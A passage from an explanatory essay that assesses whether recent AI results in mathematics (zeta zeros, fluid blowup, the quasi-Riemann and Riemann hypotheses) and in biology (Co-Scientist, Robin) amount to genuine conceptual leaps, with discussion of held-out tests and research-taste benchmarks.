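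According to Anthropic's account of the session, the sub-agents were told to check their arguments against a control case, a similar function for which the Riemann hypothesis is false. An argument that would also prove the hypothesis for that function must contain a mistake.

The new bound builds on techniques that Hugh Montgomery introduced in 1973 to study how the zeros are spaced. Those techniques assumed the Riemann hypothesis, but recent papers by Aryan, and by Baluyot and colleagues, removed that assumption. Claude combined these papers with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The combined argument puts all the zeros into a single algebraic expression, in which zeros on the line give only positive parts and zeros off it give both positive and negative parts. An inequality then gives the minimum share on the line from two averages that mathematicians know how to compute. Anthropic credits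 Claude with the "courage" to treat all the zeros together.

James Maynard, a number theorist and Fields medalist, said the approach in Claude (2026) seemed to supply a "new real idea". But he also says in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that there is no way to get from this approach to the Riemann hypothesis. The paper gives a limit of about 68.2% for arguments of this type, so the method can't be pushed much further.

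This result is a link on the ladder, but it connects ideas that were closer together than those in the unit distance disproof, because all the parts came from the study of one function. A blind search might even have found the parts. Claude's sub-agents downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new, and those papers make only 24,804 sets of three. Trying every set at 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500. But finding the right papers would not provide the step of treating all the zeros together, which may be what Maynard was praising.

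### Fluid equations: a known approach pushed further

By contrast, at least some of the results on fluids came from carrying out plans that people had already made. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Euler equations do the same for fluids without friction. The open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with some quantity, such as its speed, becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September 2026, and *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate it started about how much credit belongs to people and how much to machines.

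At about the same time, Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released proofs, with significant contributions from AI, of blowup for several related equations, including the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Tao (2026) explains that the proofs extend an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each set of ripples until it dominates the flow, just in time for the next set to be added.

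In November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that the proof follows one of the expected paths, which is to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby.

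These are major results, but by Tao's account they do not reach the first rung of the ladder, because the link between the method and the problem already existed. They also required less search, because people had already chosen the approach and the AI had to search only within it.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on hundreds of open problems, including a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Apart from the easy cases, the zeros of the zeta function lie in a strip between the vertical lines at 0 and 1, and the hypothesis puts them all on the middle line, at ½. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a sliver of the strip that narrows towards nothing. The new proof rules out zeros to the right of ⅞ and, by symmetry, to the left of ⅛.

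This limits how far the number of primes can be from the usual estimate. There are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰, and the proof limits the error in the estimate to roughly 10⁷⁰. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10⁴⁰. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version.

AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by finding hidden connections between existing concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who with Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that the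 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and describes its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible.

People had judged that the problem required a new concept, and they were wrong. They may also be wrong about other problems that sceptics offer as tests of originality. Sceptics can reply that this problem was easier than it looked, but they can say so only in hindsight.

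The proof links two comparison methods, and the new sieve might itself become a method if others use it. Four other papers in the same release cite the result, but a paper can use a theorem without using the idea behind it. An unguided search for the proof would have had to pick the two comparison methods and then find the adjustment that makes them compatible. Searching through pairs of methods is feasible, but nobody can list the possible adjustments in advance.

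### 372 problems out of about 4,000

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and its release covered 372 of them by the count of Leech and colleagues. OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. About 6% of the 4,000 were therefore fully solved. Two Google DeepMind teams had earlier reported similar figures for Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine.

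| Date in 2026 | Company | Problems tried | Problems with new results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | Google DeepMind | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| October | OpenAI | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The table shows that models fail on most of the open problems companies give them, although the announcements focus on the successes. The problems differ, so the table does not measure progress precisely.

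The solved problems may also be unusual. Daniel Litt suggests that a famous problem can have a short, clever solution because experts held on to a bad assumption, or because it needs ideas from a field that few of them know. A model that works through long lists of problems will find these first. In May, Litt thought the unit distance model had been lucky to find one, but guessed that such problems would turn out not to be rare.

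Failures on other problems do not make any of the proofs less original, but the failure rate matters in judging whether a success came from insight or persistence. On average, each published result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Even if every failure cost as much as a success, the total including failures is only about $1,000 to $11,000 per result, which is too little computing for the model to have found these proofs by brute force.

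The rate does not apply to the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for that problem. Leech and colleagues infer from this that OpenAI used far more than three hours of computing on it. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders cannot see how much help the model got with most of them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

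Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Sceptics had reason to take this result more seriously than any earlier one, because nobody had picked the problem after seeing which ones AI could solve. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that people had for decades named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters expected a proof in about 2035.

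The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, the Riemann hypothesis for curves over a finite set of numbers. That problem amounts to counting points on a curve. Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every point he wanted to count, with high multiplicity, which means that many of its derivatives are also zero there. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting multiplicity, so if each point is a zero of multiplicity 10, there can be at most 100 points.

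Mathematicians had no obvious way to do this for whole numbers, because multiplicity depends on derivatives and nobody can differentiate a whole number. In an account that Mowshowitz reprints, Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and then found the right setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

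A theta lift turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. In his example, Claude suggested chaining theta lifts together, with each lift representing one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over primes and their powers up to X, it proposed a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million.

Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result from OpenAI's release, a determinant related to Stepanov's method. The history of the idea therefore includes Stepanov, OpenAI's AI, Alpöge and Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

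An unguided search for such a proof is infeasible. If each of its 76,000 lines had 1,000 possible choices, there would be 10²²⁸⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Claude, a strong model, had also tried the problem in August without expert help and failed. By November there was a newer model, a new result to build on and guidance from a specialist, and nobody has tested which of these mattered most.

### Crediting an idea before anyone can state it

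Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean code with no comments. He had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it was over 250,000 pages long and he chose not to publish it. Three days after the announcement, Maier wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end.

Within a week, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the code with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six independent checking programs accepted it. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has also drafted a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from AI. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality,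 which rests on thirteen statements that the guide does not prove.

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, disagrees in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026). He thinks Conrad's view comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Borrowing an analogy from Litt, he compares Alpöge to someone who found a book in a vast library and took it off the shelf, so everyone can now try to read it. After a reader objected, Calegari conceded that the comparison understates what Alpöge did and that he doesn't know how to judge the achievement.

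There are large parts of the Riemann proof that nobody has ever understood. A reader of the blog pointed out that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, and mathematicians accept it. But people wrote that proof in pieces, and whoever wrote each piece understood it at the time.

A theorem can be credited immediately, but an idea can't change how people understand a problem until it reaches them. Lobachevsky rather than Saccheri gets the credit for non-Euclidean geometry for much the same reason. By that standard, most of whatever is new in the 17 million lines is not yet a conceptual leap, although it may turn out to contain several.

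The chain of theta lifts is an exception because Alpöge has stated it. It qualifies as a link because it joins a method for counting points on curves to a distant part of number theory. The same development proves the corresponding hypothesis for a family of related functions, which is some evidence of a method. The evidence that Claude thought of the chain is the account of Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. But he had planned to work on this problem since he was a student, and he had reason to claim the idea for himself.

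Whether the proof contains a new framework depends on what mathematicians do with it. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern developments in the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory to the study of symmetry. This suggests that the proof was built from known mathematics, as in every earlier case. Calegari ended his post by saying that the work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians filled a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, explain the proof.

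## Leaps in empirical science, where no proof decides

Lean can check a model's proof within seconds, but testing a model's proposed cause of a disease means growing cells, giving them a drug and measuring what happens, and the result may still be unclear. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *The Socratic PAUSE* that AI has sped up proposing ideas far more than checking them. They call the unfinished checking "verification debt". They think having more AI models assess the ideas does not reduce it, because agreement among models is not an independent check.

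Experiments can also give wrong results. Suppose that 10 out of 100 hypotheses are true, and that experiments confirm 80% of the true ones and, by chance, 5% of the false ones. They would then confirm 8 true hypotheses and 4 or 5 false ones, so about 64% of the confirmed hypotheses would be true. If only one of the 100 were true, the figure would drop to 14%. A laboratory that tests thousands of bad hypotheses will therefore confirm some of them, whereas Lean is unlikely to accept any of the thousands of bad proofs a model might send it.

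A new framework may even fail a fair test. If the Earth goes round the sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the sixteenth century, looked for this shift and did not find it, which he counted against Copernicus. Friedrich Bessel measured it in 1838. For the star he chose, it was about a third of an arcsecond, roughly 200 times too small for Tycho's instruments to detect. A search that rejected every idea that failed its first test would have rejected Copernicus's.

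Good predictions can mislead too. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Ptolemy described quite accurately how light bends in water and glass, even though he was wrong about how vision works. James Clerk Maxwell reached his equations for electromagnetism with the help of imaginary mechanical vortices. Physicists later dropped the vortices but kept the equations.

### Stolen tails

One of the best-documented cases of an AI proposing a correct hypothesis about nature concerns phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head full of DNA and a tail that latches onto a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, so most phages are confined to one species. Some pieces of DNA inside bacteria spread by exploiting phages. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (2023), from José Penadés's laboratory at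 Imperial College London, described a family of them called cf-PICIs, which make their own heads and need only a tail from a phage.

It was still unclear how one cf-PICI had got into seven species of bacteria, since no single kind of tail should get it into all of them. He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) found the answer in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, using the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. In their strain, the phage that switches on the cf-PICI has short tails that don't fit the cf-PICI's heads, so the bacteria release heads that are full of DNA but have no tails and can't infect anything. When the researchers mixed these heads with tails from *E. coli* phages, the two joined, and the tail determined which species the hybrid could enter.

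Before publishing this, the laboratory gave the puzzle to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several copies of the language model Gemini generate, critique and rank hypotheses over hours or days. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis was the right one, that cf-PICIs take tails from many different phages. Penadés was surprised enough to email Google and ask whether it had access to his computer.

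Google's system had access to Penadés's 2023 paper, according to New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* According to that paper's title, the genetic elements he studied steal tails from phages. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from outside the cell. In 2023 the laboratory had thought that they came only from phages infecting the same cell, and New Scientist suggests that the system may have succeeded because it missed this apparent limit. Penadés agreed that "everything was already published, but in different bits."

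The step was therefore short, and it barely counts as a link on the ladder of leaps, since the parts came from one field and mostly from one laboratory. It was still not trivial for a machine. Other AI systems on the market did not find the answer, and some missed it even when given the paper that described it. Co-Scientist also ranked the right hypothesis first, which matters because a laboratory can follow up only a few suggestions. Gottweis and colleagues say that some of the other hypotheses in its top five opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

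The hypothesis is also abduction in Peirce's sense, since it explains a surprising fact. But it is closer to the doctor's guess of measles than to Einstein's new principle, because heads, tails and their preferred hosts were already known.

In O'Hare's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, Imperial's researchers compare the days the system took with their own years of work, but they and the system were doing different jobs. He et al. describe the idea that heads might join with other phages' tails as the hypothesis that led them to investigate. Much of their work went into showing that it was true, by deleting genes one at a time, photographing particles under an electron microscope and counting the bacteria that had picked up the DNA.

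### Old drugs, new reasons

Google also said that Co-Scientist had found new ways to treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs it named were all well known to act against scarring, and that "there is nothing new here". Gary Peltz, the Stanford researcher who ran the tests, instead compared the system's choices with his own. He tested three drugs it had picked and two he had chosen on small lumps of liver tissue grown from human cells. Two of the system's three showed promise and neither of his did, although more published evidence supported his.

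That kind of judgement would be useful even with old drugs, but five drugs are too few to establish it. If exactly two of the five work, three drugs picked at random will include both of them 30% of the time.

It is easy to misjudge whether a result is new, even when the experiment succeeds. In 2023 Google announced that a laboratory had made about 40 new materials with the help of its GNoME system. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, reviewed them in 2024 and concluded that none was new.

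Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, goes further round the cycle than Co-Scientist, because it also analyses the results of experiments and decides what to do next. FutureHouse's *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* presents its main result, a candidate treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* describes the steps:

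1. Robin searched the literature and listed ten mechanisms that might be behind the disease. It compared them in pairs, as in a tournament, and the winner was to help a layer of cells at the back of the eye, the retinal pigment epithelium, clear away debris.
2. It assessed drugs that might have this effect.
3. People tested drugs on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the data. A compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK made the cells clear more debris.
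4. Robin went on to identify ripasudil, a ROCK blocker that doctors already use for glaucoma.

Ripasudil had also appeared in earlier work on this subject. Gao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells*, inflamed the same kind of cell with a bacterial toxin and found that ripasudil reduced the inflammation and helped the cells survive. They noted that such inflammation can lead to macular degeneration and suggested that their results could provide a new target for treating eye diseases. *Suppressing Inflammation for the Treatment of Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration* also discusses the drug in its survey of possible treatments.

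Gao and colleagues were studying inflammation, however, while Robin arrived at the drug by looking for a way to clear debris. Robin therefore gave another reason to try a drug that others had already connected with the disease, much as Swanson did for magnesium and migraine. By the historical standard, Robin rediscovered the connection, and at most the mechanism was new.

Nature published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers on 19 May 2026, alongside an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". Nature Asia (2026) reports that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and that both teams designed their systems to work with scientists. By then, according to Google DeepMind (2026), other groups were using Co-Scientist on problems such as plant immunity.

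Physics offers a clearer success. Shalyt and colleagues' list of new equations and laws from AI includes formulas that language models found for scattering amplitudes, the numbers physicists use to calculate how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. Physicists can check such a formula against a direct calculation in simple cases, without waiting for an experiment. This part of empirical science is highly mathematical, so the example is closer to the Erdős problems than to Robin.

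### Models whose reading stops in 1913

In the biological cases, the answer, or much of it, had already been published. Held-out discovery tests try to rule that out. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is among those who have proposed testing whether a model trained only on text from before relativity could come up with the theory.

Several groups have now trained models on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well some of them predict text from before and after their training cutoffs. The measure is bits per byte, which for English is roughly bits per letter. This is the training penalty calculated with base-2 logarithms, so lower is better.

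| Model | Training text ends | Adjustable numbers | Bits per byte, earlier text | Bits per byte, later text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 1.650 | 1.960 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison | 2023 | 8 billion | 0.855 | 1.214 |

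For relativity, it matters a good deal when a model's training text ends. Einstein had the equivalence principle in 1907, so text that ends in 1913 may include it. A model trained on that text would only have to complete the last stage, finding the right equations, which Zahavy thinks a modern model could manage anyway. Talkie-1930's text may include the finished theory. GPT-1900's text ends early enough to test the jump Zahavy has in mind, but the model is small and weak, so its failure would be little evidence about what a strong one could do.

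A strong model of this kind is hard to make because there is so little old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a 3.1-billion-word collection of Polish writing from before 1918. Even at two tokens a word, that is about 6 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the ten trillion that a large modern model might be trained on. A single institution digitised four fifths of the collection.

*Chronologic* (2026) measures this drawback. On questions that test knowledge, the version of Talkie-1930 trained to follow instructions scored 22.6, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Talkie scored higher on how authentic its writing seemed, 32.1 to Gemini's 27.4. Making a model that sounds like 1930 is easier than making one that knows as much as a good physicist did then. These scores also measure how well a model represents the past, not whether it can go beyond it.

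#### Leakage

Collections of old texts also contain newer material, such as a modern introduction, a later footnote or a misdated book. *Wieszcz-XIX* estimates that the known newer material makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of its collection. That is between 1.2 and 12 million words, or 12 to 120 books of 100,000 words each. One page would be enough to reveal to a model trained on the collection that gravity bends light.

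Copies of test documents in the training text are also hard to find. *Wieszcz-XIX* checks for them by looking for shared runs of five words, but two editions of a book with different spelling share few of these. A model can therefore have been trained on another edition of a test document without the check detecting it.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese from before 1840 and tries to test whether later material leaked into its training. The test uses year-by-year histories compiled after 1840 and measures the model's surprise for each year, meaning how poorly it predicts the text. If nothing leaked, surprise should be higher for later years. But other models trained on older text also predicted the later years less well, including one whose training collection contained the test work itself, so a rise in surprise is weak evidence that nothing leaked. The measure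 is also an average over many pages, so it could miss a discovery that leaked through a single page.

#### Prompts that give the answer away

Even a model with no trace of the discovery in its training data needs a question, and whoever writes the question knows the answer. Asking a model what a man falling from a roof would feel gives it the start of Einstein's idea. If a physicist in 1907 could have pursued 1,000 directions and the prompt narrows them to 10, the prompt has supplied two of the three factors of ten needed to reach the right one.

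People can also help a model after it has answered. If a model writes 1,000 essays about gravity and a physicist who knows general relativity picks the best one, the physicist is judging them with knowledge from after 1915. A fairer test would mix the useful clue with many that lead nowhere and make the model choose among its own answers.

The Co-Scientist experiment met these standards better than one might expect. It was close to a held-out test because the laboratory's result was unpublished, and the system ranked its own hypotheses. It also used a modern model, which avoided the weakness of models trained only on old texts. But the researchers asked about a puzzle they knew had a neat solution, and they supplied the paper that contained most of it. Laboratories could repeat the design with other unpublished results, fix the questions in advance and report every failure. This seems a more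 promising way to test today's models than waiting for a strong model trained only on text up to 1900, though each result can be used only until it is published.

### Measuring judgement about experiments

When tests are slow, a researcher's choice of what to test matters more than the number of ideas. Two benchmarks from 2026 are attempts to measure this judgement, often called research taste, and their results seem to conflict.

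*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training text for a language model. The tested model describes an experiment, a second model carries it out, and the tested model reads the report and designs the next experiment. The tested model may not write or run experiment code, and the second model is the same in every run. Each run gets 40 hours on one high-end chip.

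Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked under the same rules and without AI help in designing experiments. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the best human needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This means it matched the experts' final result after roughly 17 hours of computing instead of 40, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, ignoring how quickly they got there, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models' efficiency has therefore improved faster than their ability to find results that people would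 not.

TASTE, a benchmark that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, measures how well models judge research proposals before anyone carries them out. A model reads two proposals for research on AI safety and picks the better one, and its score is how often it agrees with experts. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

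In 19 out of 20 series of 92 coin tosses, between about 40% and 60% come up heads. The best model's 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and TASTE is little use for comparing models that score near 50%. The gap between 60% and 77% is larger and harder to attribute to luck.

Jaffe and Sherburn note that one reason the results differ is that TASTE scores a model against experts' preferences, whereas TasteVal scores it against the results of experiments. A model that disagrees with experts may have better or worse judgement than they do, and nobody will know which until someone carries out the proposals. Experts have been wrong together before, as they were about the unit distance conjecture. That is a reason to doubt their preferences a little, but not to think that the models are right where they differ.

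The more important difference is feedback. In TasteVal, a model that starts with a poor idea gets the result and can try something else, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems whose results are quick and easy to verify. In TASTE, the model gets one guess. Models can therefore be excellent at learning from a series of experiments but poor at predicting which project is worth years of work. TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so it doesn't test the ability to choose one, which is part of taste. TASTE is more relevant to slow sciences, but its measurements are less reliable.

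### What carries over from mathematics

OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems the company gave it. People could identify the correct solutions by checking them, and the failures used a modest amount of computing. Suppose a model proposed answers to 4,000 questions in biology and was again right about roughly 240 of them. The right and wrong answers would sound equally confident, and a laboratory that could test ten a year would need 400 years to test them all. The model would have had just as many good ideas, but most would be of no use because nobody would know which they were.

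If the model could reliably rank a right answer among its first ten, the laboratory would have one within a year. Co-Scientist did this once, when most of the answer had already been published, but the TASTE results give little reason to expect that models can do it in general.

AI's record in mathematics should carry over best to fields where ideas can be tested quickly, whether against nature or a substitute for it. These include machine-learning research, the more mathematical parts of physics, and perhaps chemistry in automated laboratories, where robots run the experiments a model designs. Elsewhere, the record shows that models can combine distant results and drop an assumption that experts share, which are useful abilities in any science, but not that they can tell without a checker when they have done so.

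Mathematics offers little evidence about whether AI can create new scientific frameworks, because mathematicians have yet to identify a new framework among AI's proofs. Jeannot wrote in June 2026 that AI's capacity for paradigm shifts in science remained unproven, and neither Co-Scientist nor Robin has changed that. If AI did produce a new framework, scientists might have to wait for evidence to test it, as they did with general relativity. Einstein published his final equations in 1915, but astronomers could not test his prediction about starlight until the eclipse of 1919.
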